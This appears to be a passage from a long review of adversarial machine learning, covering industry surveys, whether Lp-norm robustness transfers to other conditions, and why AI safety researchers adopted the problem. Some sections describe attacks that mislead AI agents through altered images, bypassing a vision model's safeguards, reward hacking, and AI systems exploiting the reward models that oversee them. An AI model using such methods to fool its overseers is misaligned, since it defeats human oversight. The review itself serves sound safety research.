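Surveys of companies could reveal attacks that never became public. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. When asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because these organisations had no cars or drones. One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing emails and malware, called the whole subject "futuristic". But 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer said they lacked the tools to secure their systems.

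Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but when they described what had happened, only five answers concerned attacks on machine learning itself. Three of those five were evasion. In one, job applicants had flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. That leaves one fairly clear case of evasion, and it had nothing to do with small changes to pictures. (One of the two poisoning cases was an inside job. Workers who labeled training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the labeling.)

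A later survey offers the research more support. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. They compared the answers with the requirements of the six most-studied attacks, including evasion, and found that each attack was possible against some of the systems. But outsiders often had no access to a model, and black-box attacks often assumed an unrealistic number of queries. The results show that somebody could submit altered inputs to some of these systems, but the survey did not cover whether an attacker would have any reason to keep the alterations small.

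Work on commercial services also suggests that attacks are harder outside the laboratory. Earlier papers had reported black-box attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tried such attacks on commercial cloud image classifiers and found that the attacks were less effective than reported, partly because mistakes in earlier experiments had made them look more effective than they were.

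The newest evidence mostly supports the same conclusion, but some of it repeats earlier work. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a Microsoft team that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. The finding comes from work on many real products, but the attackers were employees, and the paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its account of what criminals do. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients or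 query it freely, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust each one at will. This paper also cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder has used gradients, so it isn't an independent search for such attacks.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. These findings are weak evidence at most because the sample was so small.

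Defenders of the standard rules could reply that security research should prepare for attacks before they happen. Criminals may guess because guessing still works, and may turn to optimisation once companies block the easy tricks. Gilmer and colleagues agreed that researchers should consider hypothetical threats, but wanted them to favour situations that resemble real ones. AI agents that can write attacks may also make expert knowledge much easier to get. But an attacker could use that expertise to find visible changes too, and would still need a reason to prefer small ones.

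### Cases where a change should be hard to see

People have since proposed several attackers who might have such a reason. Phishers are one of the more natural candidates, because the victim has to believe the page. Some detectors look for the logos of well-known brands, and researchers have evaded them by altering a logo in ways that people can't see. To test how much appearances matter, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of those in the test, but a few well-made ones deceived almost everybody, including people with expertise in computing. So a phisher has good reason to make a page look right, but it only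 has to look plausible, because visitors don't have the genuine page next to it for comparison. That makes it a non-suspicious input, which the attacker can build from scratch.

Visual ad-blockers, which use a classifier to recognise advertisements by their appearance, fit the standard rules better. Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied attacks on them in 2019. The blocker runs on the visitor's own computer, so a website's owner can download it and inspect its weights, which makes white-box access realistic. The owner also has a particular advertisement to show, and the advertiser won't want it spoiled. Nobody checks the classifier's decision, because a visitor who sees an advertisement can't undo having seen it. Yet the advertiser would hardly object to a new border or a different background colour, and the owner can also redesign the page around the advertisement. Small changes are convenient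 here, but the attacker can make many other changes, so this is a content-preserving perturbation.

Artists may have the best reason of any attacker to keep a change small. Tools such as Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, slightly alter a digital painting before the artist puts it online. An image generator trained on the altered painting should then learn the wrong style. The artist is technically the attacker, and wants the altered painting to look like the original because it is the artist's own work.

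This case departs from the standard rules in other respects. The altered painting is meant to affect a model during training, whereas the standard attacker faces a trained model. The artist has to move first, and once the painting is online, the company can try any number of ways to remove the changes. The artist judges how much change is acceptable, and Glaze limits it with a learned measure of visual similarity instead of an Lp norm. The sides are also reversed, because a model that resisted small perturbations would help the company that wants to copy the style.

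The most recent candidate is an attack on an AI agent that looks at images while it carries out a task, for example by reading web pages. An attacker might alter an image so that the agent misinterprets it and does something its user didn't ask for. If the user is watching the same screen, a conspicuous change could give the attack away, and the agent may act before anyone has checked how it interpreted the image. The case therefore meets both conditions that the cheques and licence plates failed to meet. It is less clear that the change has to be small. Many agents work with nobody watching, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used a plainly visible change to bypass the safeguards of a model that reads images. The attacker can usually choose the image too, and so needs only one that looks ordinary on the page. A defence that holds within 8/255 of a randomly drawn photograph would cover very few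 of the images the attacker could use.

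## Does robustness to small perturbations carry over to other conditions?

A defence against small perturbations could be useful even if no attacker keeps to them, provided that solving this toy problem helps with harder ones. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that it did. The best defences directly optimised the score under the standard rules and didn't seem to hold up under other rules. Later experiments gave more varied results, which depend heavily on the condition the robustness is meant to carry over to.

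### Norms and human judgement

The norm ball is meant to contain only pictures that people would label in the same way. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested this with 399 people recruited online, who each labelled 25 small pictures, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw ordinary adversarial examples, which only had to fool a network. The third saw pictures with changes of about the same size, but designed to mislead people as well. The attacks targeted the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

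| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand to get the 3%. For the photographs, a program kept the norm fixed while lowering a standard measure of structural similarity. The limits for photographs were high: 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the limit on the RobustBench leaderboard. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower limits. The study still shows that two changes with the same norm can affect people very differently.

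A change can also have a large norm and hardly matter to anyone, like the one-pixel shift of a white line. Sharif and colleagues show two photographs slightly rotated and shifted, and in each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values differ from the original.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several other measures of perturbation size with people's judgements of when a change becomes just noticeable. None matched those judgements, including structural similarity and distances between a neural network's internal representations. The L3 norm, which is rarely used, came closest but still left a lot of the variation unexplained.

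*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this. If a distance always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new picture perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as the classification problem itself.

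### Changes outside the ball

By July 2018, nobody had broken the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues under the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues tested it against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. Their background attack, which freely changed every pixel more than two steps from the ink, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network or its training data. It took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

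Both attacks make changes that are large in every Lp norm. A ball big enough to include the background changes would also include digits of other classes, so Gilmer and colleagues concluded that better defences within the standard rules were unlikely to help. The network's claimed robustness did not cover such changes. But people read these digits easily, and a network that had learned to recognise digits by their shape should have classified at least some of them correctly.

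Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the first layer of a network trained on MNIST against L-infinity attacks ignored any pixel value below a threshold. Most pixels in MNIST are black, and an L-infinity attacker can't raise any of them far enough to cross the threshold, so most of the attack has no effect. An L1 or L2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels and push them over it. The network had learned a defense suited to one norm and to black-and-white images, and its accuracy was 6.8% when the attacker could choose among the three norms.

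The threshold also hides the gradient, as rounding the pixel values does, so Tramèr and Boneh needed gradient-free attacks to find the weakness. When they then trained a network against all three norms at once, it learned the same trick and reached only about 50% accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for L1. They also included rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. In the last two columns of the table, the attacker can choose whichever kind of change works on each image.

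| Trained against | L-infinity only | L-infinity or L1 | L-infinity or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | not reported |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | not reported | 0.0% |
| Both kinds in the column | not shown | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Robustness carried over from L1 to L-infinity. A network that had never trained on L-infinity attacks kept 53.4% accuracy under them, whereas an undefended network's accuracy fell to zero. Much less robustness carried over from L-infinity, the norm that most papers studied, to L1. Training against both worked fairly well, though accuracy was about five points lower than with separate networks. But when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

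Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some conflict between robustness to L-infinity and L1 attacks is unavoidable in a simple artificial dataset, though they do not claim that photographs must behave this way. Each input has one strong feature, which usually indicates the right class, and many weak ones, each only slightly informative. An L-infinity attacker can reverse the combined evidence of the weak features by shifting each one slightly, but can't flip the strong feature. An L1 attacker can flip the strong feature by concentrating the whole perturbation on it. A classifier therefore has to rely on features that one of the two attackers can corrupt. For suitable limits on perturbation size, no classifier's accuracy averages above 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

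Experiments on larger images give similar results. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) starts from the view that no single, simply defined kind of perturbation is likely to cover what a deployed model will encounter. According to Tramèr and Boneh, its ImageNet results show that training on one kind of perturbation doesn't make a network robust to others.

The problem persists in newer defences. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested leading CIFAR-10 networks against several norms and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. Talluri is a single independent researcher, and some gap is inevitable because the worst case can't be better than the average. Talluri also describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random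 guessing. An attacker who can choose from all 180 combinations is very strong, but real attackers are also free to choose their attacks.

### Attacks that nobody trained for

A defender who can't list the attacks in advance can replace the Lp norm with a measure closer to human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the attacker with LPIPS, a similarity measure computed from a neural network's internal values. In a study with human participants, LPIPS corresponded well to how noticeable several kinds of attack were, including recolouring and spatial distortion. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that a defence built on LPIPS could generalise well to attacks it had not been designed for. This is some of the better evidence that solving a bounded problem can lead to wider robustness, though the bound here is not an Lp norm.

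The measure of similarity is now a network too, which is a drawback because it can also be fooled. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* shows that changes nobody can see often reverse which of two pictures such a measure rates as closer to a third. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that an attacker could fool the classifier and the similarity network at the same time, so a proof of robustness relying on that network would be unsound.

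In 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues dropped the limit on perturbation size in their Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest. A defender submits a classifier that tells birds from bicycles. The classifier may decline to answer when unsure, but it must answer for most ordinary pictures. An attacker may submit any picture that people agree clearly shows a bird or a bicycle, and wins if the classifier confidently mislabels even one. The contest began with a warm-up against a fixed set of attacks. No published result shows a defence surviving the open stage planned to follow it.

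An unclaimed prize is weak evidence that the task is impossible, since too few people may have tried. The contest also requires people to check what each winning picture shows, and avoiding that check is the main convenience of the norm ball.

### When the ball contains another class

A ball can also be too large. If the budget exceeds the smallest change that gives a picture a different true class, the ball contains a picture of something else. A classifier that gives the original picture's correct label to the whole ball must get that other picture wrong. With a smaller budget, a classifier can be robust throughout the ball and still fail on larger changes that leave the true class the same.

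*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) calls a picture an invariance-based adversarial example if it has been altered enough to change its correct label but the classifier still gives the old one. The usual attack changes the classifier's label when the correct label has not changed. In the extreme case, a classifier calls everything a 3. No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust in the ordinary sense but useless. A less extreme classifier first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. It resists most small changes, but this step can make a 1 and a carefully altered 4 identical before classification.

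To see whether real defences have this flaw, the same group wrote a program that compares each MNIST test digit with slightly rotated and shifted training digits from other classes. It picks the closest one and alters the test digit to look more like it, as far as the perturbation limit allows. In the 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

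| Attack | Success in changing people's label |
|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels on average, by program | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

On images where changes bounded at 0.3 made people see a different digit, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and the adversarially trained network never did. The defended networks also did worse than the undefended one when the bound was 0.4 and when the changes were bounded in L0.

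One of the networks was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of MNIST test digits under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest. However, it matched the labels that people gave these altered digits only 63% of the time, and its accuracy on the handmade ones was 12%. The proof correctly showed that the network's label would not change, but the claim of robustness also assumed that the label should stay the same.

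A budget of 0.4 is larger than the usual 0.3, and the handmade digits were drawn to exploit the difference. However, training with a smaller budget doesn't remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the larger the budget, the less the networks agreed with people. On changes of 0.3 or more, a network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less than an undefended one did. This insensitivity extended beyond the training budget, although robustness usually stops near it.

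A network like this can still get excellent test scores because MNIST digits are centred and upright, which makes crude cues more reliable than they would be on handwriting in general. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, and L-infinity changes of 0.4 don't remove that cue. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, but with large perturbation budgets the networks still did worse than an undefended one.

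The evidence for photographs is thinner. Tramèr and colleagues show that a change with an L2 norm of 19 can replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. No network at the time was robust to changes nearly that large, so the conflict had not yet arisen in practice. Tramèr and colleagues also point to CIFAR-10 defences aimed at a budget of 32/255, which is enough to turn one class into another. The conflict is much rarer at the standard 8/255, but the 727 invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found in 2024 show that it has begun to matter there too.

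### In what sense is small-ball robustness necessary?

Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers don't stay within a norm ball and that the practical effect of this research is unclear. They defend it because they consider robustness within the ball a "minimal requirement" for using a model safely where security is critical.

Suppose we want a classifier to keep its label under every change that preserves the true class. If all changes in a small ball preserve the true class, robustness in that ball is necessary, because a classifier that fails there also fails the wider requirement. It isn't sufficient, because a classifier can be robust inside the ball and fail outside it, as the MNIST network did when someone drew a line across the digit.

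The argument that robustness is a minimal requirement depends on every picture in the ball having the same true class. If the ball crosses a class boundary, a perfect classifier changes its answer somewhere inside and fails the robustness test. A classifier can then pass the test for that picture and budget only by misclassifying some pictures in the ball.

Mangal and colleagues state this condition openly. Their proof that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack makes two assumptions:

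- Natural inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart.
- The true label is the same throughout the ball around each natural input.

They consider the first assumption well supported on standard datasets and say it makes the second feasible. On MNIST, though, the first can hold while the second fails. In Goodfellow's comparison, the closest digits of different classes were 0.76 apart, more than twice 0.3. Yet with a perturbation size of 0.3, the program of Tramèr and colleagues changed the labels people gave to 21 of 100 digits. The dataset has no digits in the gap between the classes, but an attacker can create digits there that people read differently from the nearest original.

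Where both assumptions hold, the argument is sound, but it doesn't follow that the small ball is the right place to start. A researcher can meet a necessary condition with a method that doesn't extend beyond it, like the threshold in the MNIST network. Mangal and colleagues reply that the methods do extend. Rotated pictures don't fit in an Lp ball of pixel changes, but researchers can describe a rotation by its angle, limit the angle and reuse much of the same mathematics. They also point out that a proof about a set of changes requires an exact definition of the set, and that no one has such a definition for "looks the same to a person". These are good reasons to develop proof techniques on norm balls, but weaker reasons to expect that a network with a high score on the norm ball will be robust elsewhere.

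### Random noise and natural changes

Outside the laboratory, sensor noise, lens blur and changes in the weather spoil pictures more often than attacks do. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on probabilistic robustness, the probability that a correctly labelled picture keeps its label under random noise. It reports that adversarial training improves this robustness "for free", usually by more than methods designed to improve it, and suggests there may be little practical need for those methods.

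Their measure includes only pictures that the network labelled correctly before noise was added. This is reasonable for measuring stability, but it leaves out the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Multiplying the measure by clean accuracy gives the share of all test pictures that a network labels correctly both with and without the noise. The table shows this share for three of their CIFAR-10 networks, with uniform noise of up to the stated size per pixel value.

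| Training | Clean accuracy | Labels kept, noise 0.12 | Overall, noise 0.03 | Overall, noise 0.08 | Overall, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

At a noise level of 0.03, roughly the standard budget of 8/255, even the ordinary network does better overall than the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training helps a lot when the noise is heavy, but adding Gaussian noise to the training pictures helps just as much at 0.12 and more at the lower levels, and it lowers clean accuracy by only 1.5 points. Robustness to small perturbations therefore carries over to random noise, but someone who only cared about noise could get the benefit with less loss of clean accuracy by training on Gaussian noise. The case for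 adversarial training is better when noise and attacks both matter. The network in the last row has 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained with uniform noise has 0%.

Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks better at recognising noisy and blurred pictures but worse at recognising foggy or low-contrast ones. They argued that attacks on ordinary networks mostly use fine detail, so adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarser patterns, which fog disturbs.

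Natural variation is the hardest test, because the changes to the images don't follow a formula. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, some artificial and some natural, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. This is fairly strong evidence against the original hope, because the study covers many networks and most users of a classifier face natural variation.

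### What the perturbations revealed about learning

The best result in favour of the formulation concerns how networks learn, and it doesn't depend on any defence working. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues asked whether adversarial perturbations are meaningless flaws or contain something that networks legitimately use. They gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a small L2 perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it differently, then relabelled the picture with the new class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled.

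A new network trained from scratch on these pictures correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary, unaltered ones, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class was always relabelled as the next one, so anything visible in the picture pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7%. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that correlate with the classes in normal photographs.

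Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features. They help a network predict the class, but people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. On this account, attacks work because training rewards accuracy and the network uses any pattern that improves it, not because the network is malfunctioning. This also helps explain why attacks transfer, since different networks trained on similar pictures will learn the same patterns. And it suggests that robust networks lose clean accuracy because adversarial training removes some of the useful evidence. Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite flaw in MNIST, where some cues, like the number of bright pixels, are too robust.

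If adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that people can see, its workings should be easier to interpret. Some evidence supports this. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss for each pixel and found that it looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the outlines of the object for robust ones. Large perturbations of a robust network's input can also gradually turn a picture into a recognisable member of another class. Tramèr and colleagues mention a related finding that in robust networks it is hard to find two pictures of different classes with nearly the same internal representation. They reconcile this with their own results, which seem to contradict it, by explaining that it concerns the scores inside the network and not its final label. A clearer gradient still falls far short of explaining a network's decision, and the early comparisons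 relied mostly on looking at the plots.

Robust networks can also be better starting points for other tasks. Hadi Salman and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with and without adversarial training, then adapted them to a dozen other image datasets. The robust networks often did better on the new task, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. The best perturbation budget varied by dataset, so a user would have to try several.

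Mangal and colleagues list both of these benefits among their reasons for continuing, along with better detection of unfamiliar inputs and more stable image generators. They cite studies for each but don't say how large the effects are, and a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. More speculatively, they suggest that more robust models could make whole systems safer. They note that more accurate vision models allow stronger formal guarantees for the machines that use them, and that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust. But those inputs may just be the easy ones, and adversarial training has usually lowered overall accuracy.

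## Why did AI safety researchers take up the problem?

AI safety researchers became interested in adversarial examples before anyone knew how far robustness to small perturbations would transfer to other conditions. They had several reasons, only some of which involved the norm ball. They also gave the subject more prominence over time, treating it in 2016 as a special case of another problem and by 2021 as half of a main research area.

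### From a special case to a research area

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed AI systems. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The robot should avoid harmful side effects (such as knocking over a vase), avoid gaming its reward, learn from limited human supervision, explore without doing damage, and cope with places unlike those it trained in.

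"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking, one of its five problems. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The designers could reward it for a clean office instead, but then a neural network would have to learn what "clean" means, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The robot might find an arrangement of the office that the network scores very highly but nobody would call clean. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as one possible remedy, but warned that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking.

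In this account, the robot acts as the attacker merely by pursuing its reward, and no outside attacker is involved. Attacks by people fell under security, which the paper lists near the end as a related subject.

Eight months later, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) presented adversarial examples as a safety problem in their own right. Goodfellow and his five co-authors called them a concrete problem that researchers could work on in the short term, but one hard enough to need serious effort. AI safety researchers usually asked how to control agents much more intelligent than people, but adversarial examples showed that simple algorithms already behaved in ways nobody intended. The post also warned about altered stop signs, a scenario that Goodfellow and four colleagues criticised the next year.

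In February 2018, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, raised the more general concern that a powerful AI system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails badly, so good average performance isn't enough. Christiano wanted a model that never produces an output its overseer would judge catastrophic. He thought the difficulty of building one was among the most likely reasons alignment might prove impossible with existing kinds of machine learning. He proposed three approaches: adversarial training, verification, and looking inside the model to work out what it is computing. He illustrated the first two with examples from research on small perturbations.

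In Christiano's version of adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the model then trains on those inputs. The search may never find all of them. Christiano supposed that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A day of searching would then find about 16 failures, and searching a thousand times as long would add only about ten more. The world is much larger than any training procedure, so failures that the adversary had missed would still occur there.

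Verification would avoid this by proving that no input causes a catastrophe, but the proof needs an exact definition of "catastrophe". Christiano wrote that this problem seemed unfixable at first. One of his suggestions was to prove that the model agrees with a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer. The slow model would be needed only for the proof, so its speed wouldn't matter once the system was in use. He didn't think this or his other suggestions were satisfactory on their own.

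Norm-ball research never had to solve that problem because it starts with the specification that the label must stay the same everywhere in the ball. Christiano therefore borrowed techniques from a setting that left out one of the hardest parts of his problem.

DeepMind's safety researchers gave adversarial inputs a more prominent place. They sorted technical safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, according to the September 2018 announcement *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, report that DeepMind's description of robustness covered distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. Of these three, only adversarial inputs had not been among the five problems of 2016.

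Another DeepMind group, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), described robustness in the language of software engineering. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, they defined a bug as any behaviour that conflicts with a system's specification. A specification could require, for example, that a network keep the same label under small perturbations, avoid catastrophic failures, or make predictions that obey the laws of physics. Engineers could test whether a network met a specification, train it to do so, or prove that it did.

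One of their proof methods is interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each unit in the network can take. Suppose a unit doubles one pixel value and subtracts another. If the first is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.3, the unit's output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The method repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no perturbation in the ball can change the label. The ranges take little computation, so researchers can also train the network to narrow them.

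Kohli and colleagues called small perturbations of images "an excellent testbed" for such methods, but wanted to move on to specifications that matter directly in the world. They had already begun to do so by testing agents in simulated environments, where an adversary found within minutes failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. Agents that matched people on average at navigating mazes failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. The adversary in that test still searched for the worst case, but it could choose the whole maze instead of having to stay within a norm ball around an original.

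By 2021 the subject had its own place in a research agenda. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They split robustness into withstanding rare events and withstanding adversaries, and kept adversaries on the agenda because systems that detect malware or intruders fail if someone can deceive them. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper.

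They also criticised how researchers were studying the problem. They wrote that simplified problems help a field make progress, but that researchers should avoid focusing too heavily on any one of them. They suggested studying attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender doesn't know in advance. Defenders might also have advantages that the standard rules leave out. For example, a car with several cameras could check for inconsistencies between them.

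Gilmer and colleagues had made much the same criticism three years earlier, also citing malware and copyright filters. But *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also recommended better adversarial training, more training data and stronger certificates. Researchers studying norm-bounded examples were already working on these, so they could take the agenda as a reason either to change direction or to continue.

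### What safety researchers hoped to gain

Adversarial examples gave safety researchers a present-day case of the kind of failure they feared, in which a system does well on average but fails badly on an input that someone deliberately searched for. Small perturbations make the case especially clear because a person can still easily recognize the image. But a few demonstrations are enough to show that such failures happen, so this reason doesn't justify spending years raising robust accuracy at a perturbation bound of 8/255.

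The norm ball also gave researchers a problem on which they could measure progress. They could compare defences by a single number, whereas nobody had a comparable score for whether a robot understood "clean". This reason best fits the standard rules, because the fixed budget and copied labels make measurement easy. Measurability justifies work on defences only to the extent that the gains carry over to other problems, and the evidence on that is mixed.

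Safety researchers also wanted common ground with mainstream machine learning. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for academics, many of whom wouldn't have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Adversarial robustness was a topic these readers already knew. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Kohli rejected the idea that safety is a separate job, comparing it to building a bridge and then leaving a few specialists to make sure it doesn't fall down. A drawback of the overlap was that people could call their existing work safety research without changing it.

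The reason most specific to AI safety concerns systems that oversee other systems. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, made the argument at length in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on "helper" systems to train or check it. A common helper is a reward model, a network that learns to predict how people would rate an output. The reward model scores the main system's outputs during training because people can't read them all.

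Training changes the main system in whatever way raises the reward model's score, whether or not people would like the result. This resembles a PGD attack on a classifier, except that here the training program is what pushes up another network's output. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, also describes the training process as a kind of adversary and notes that experiments have shown it exploiting flaws in reward models. FAR.AI notes that reward models for language models can give high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore penalise the main system for moving too far from where it started.

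The FAR.AI researchers used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate several alignment plans by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. They rated the risk highest where the helper provides the training signal, and lower for tools that only inspect the finished system, since training doesn't reward the system for fooling them. But if a developer keeps adjusting and retraining a system until it passes inspection, some of that incentive returns.

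FAR.AI's experiments with the board game Go suggest that even a very capable helper may need special effort to be robust. Its researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any person, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Letting KataGo look further ahead had defeated an earlier adversary, but this one still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. This is good evidence that a program can play excellently on average and still have serious weaknesses, though Go is only one game and an overseer's task is very different.

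FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness at 20% before transformative AI and 45% afterwards, with a 35% chance of never solving it. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so a system that an opponent could trick into a somewhat worse trade would still pass. This standard is much looser than 100% robust accuracy because it tolerates errors, but also stricter because it covers every kind of input.

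The argument gives safety researchers a strong reason to care about robustness but little reason to study the norm ball, because a main system can produce any output and doesn't have to stay close to an original. FAR.AI itself called Lp perturbations "a limited threat model" and image classification a poor stand-in for transformative AI. It preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper has weaknesses, partly because many people had already worked on robustness with only modest success.

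### A research problem or a threat?

In March 2019, the AI researcher Catherine Olsson published *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, which offered a way to separate some of these reasons by distinguishing unsolved research problems from threats that someone faces in the real world. It grew out of short talks on why anyone should care about adversarial examples. Olsson wrote that machine-learning experts usually know which they mean, but journalists and people in policy often miss the difference.

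The distinction drew on one Abram Demski had made about agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. People may work on a puzzle because they are confused about something basic, or because they expect the answer to serve a particular practical purpose. Olsson noticed that people in both fields ran into the same confusion when they tried to justify their work.

One reader of Olsson's post wasn't sure that researchers agreed with this. Many papers introduced new kinds of adversarial example without explaining what research problem they addressed. The reader suggested that the authors might have thought of their work as basic research but presented it as practical because they thought reviewers expected that. The reader also compared the research-problem view with theoretical work in AI safety, where researchers try to clarify a concept by making assumptions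 that everyone knows are false.

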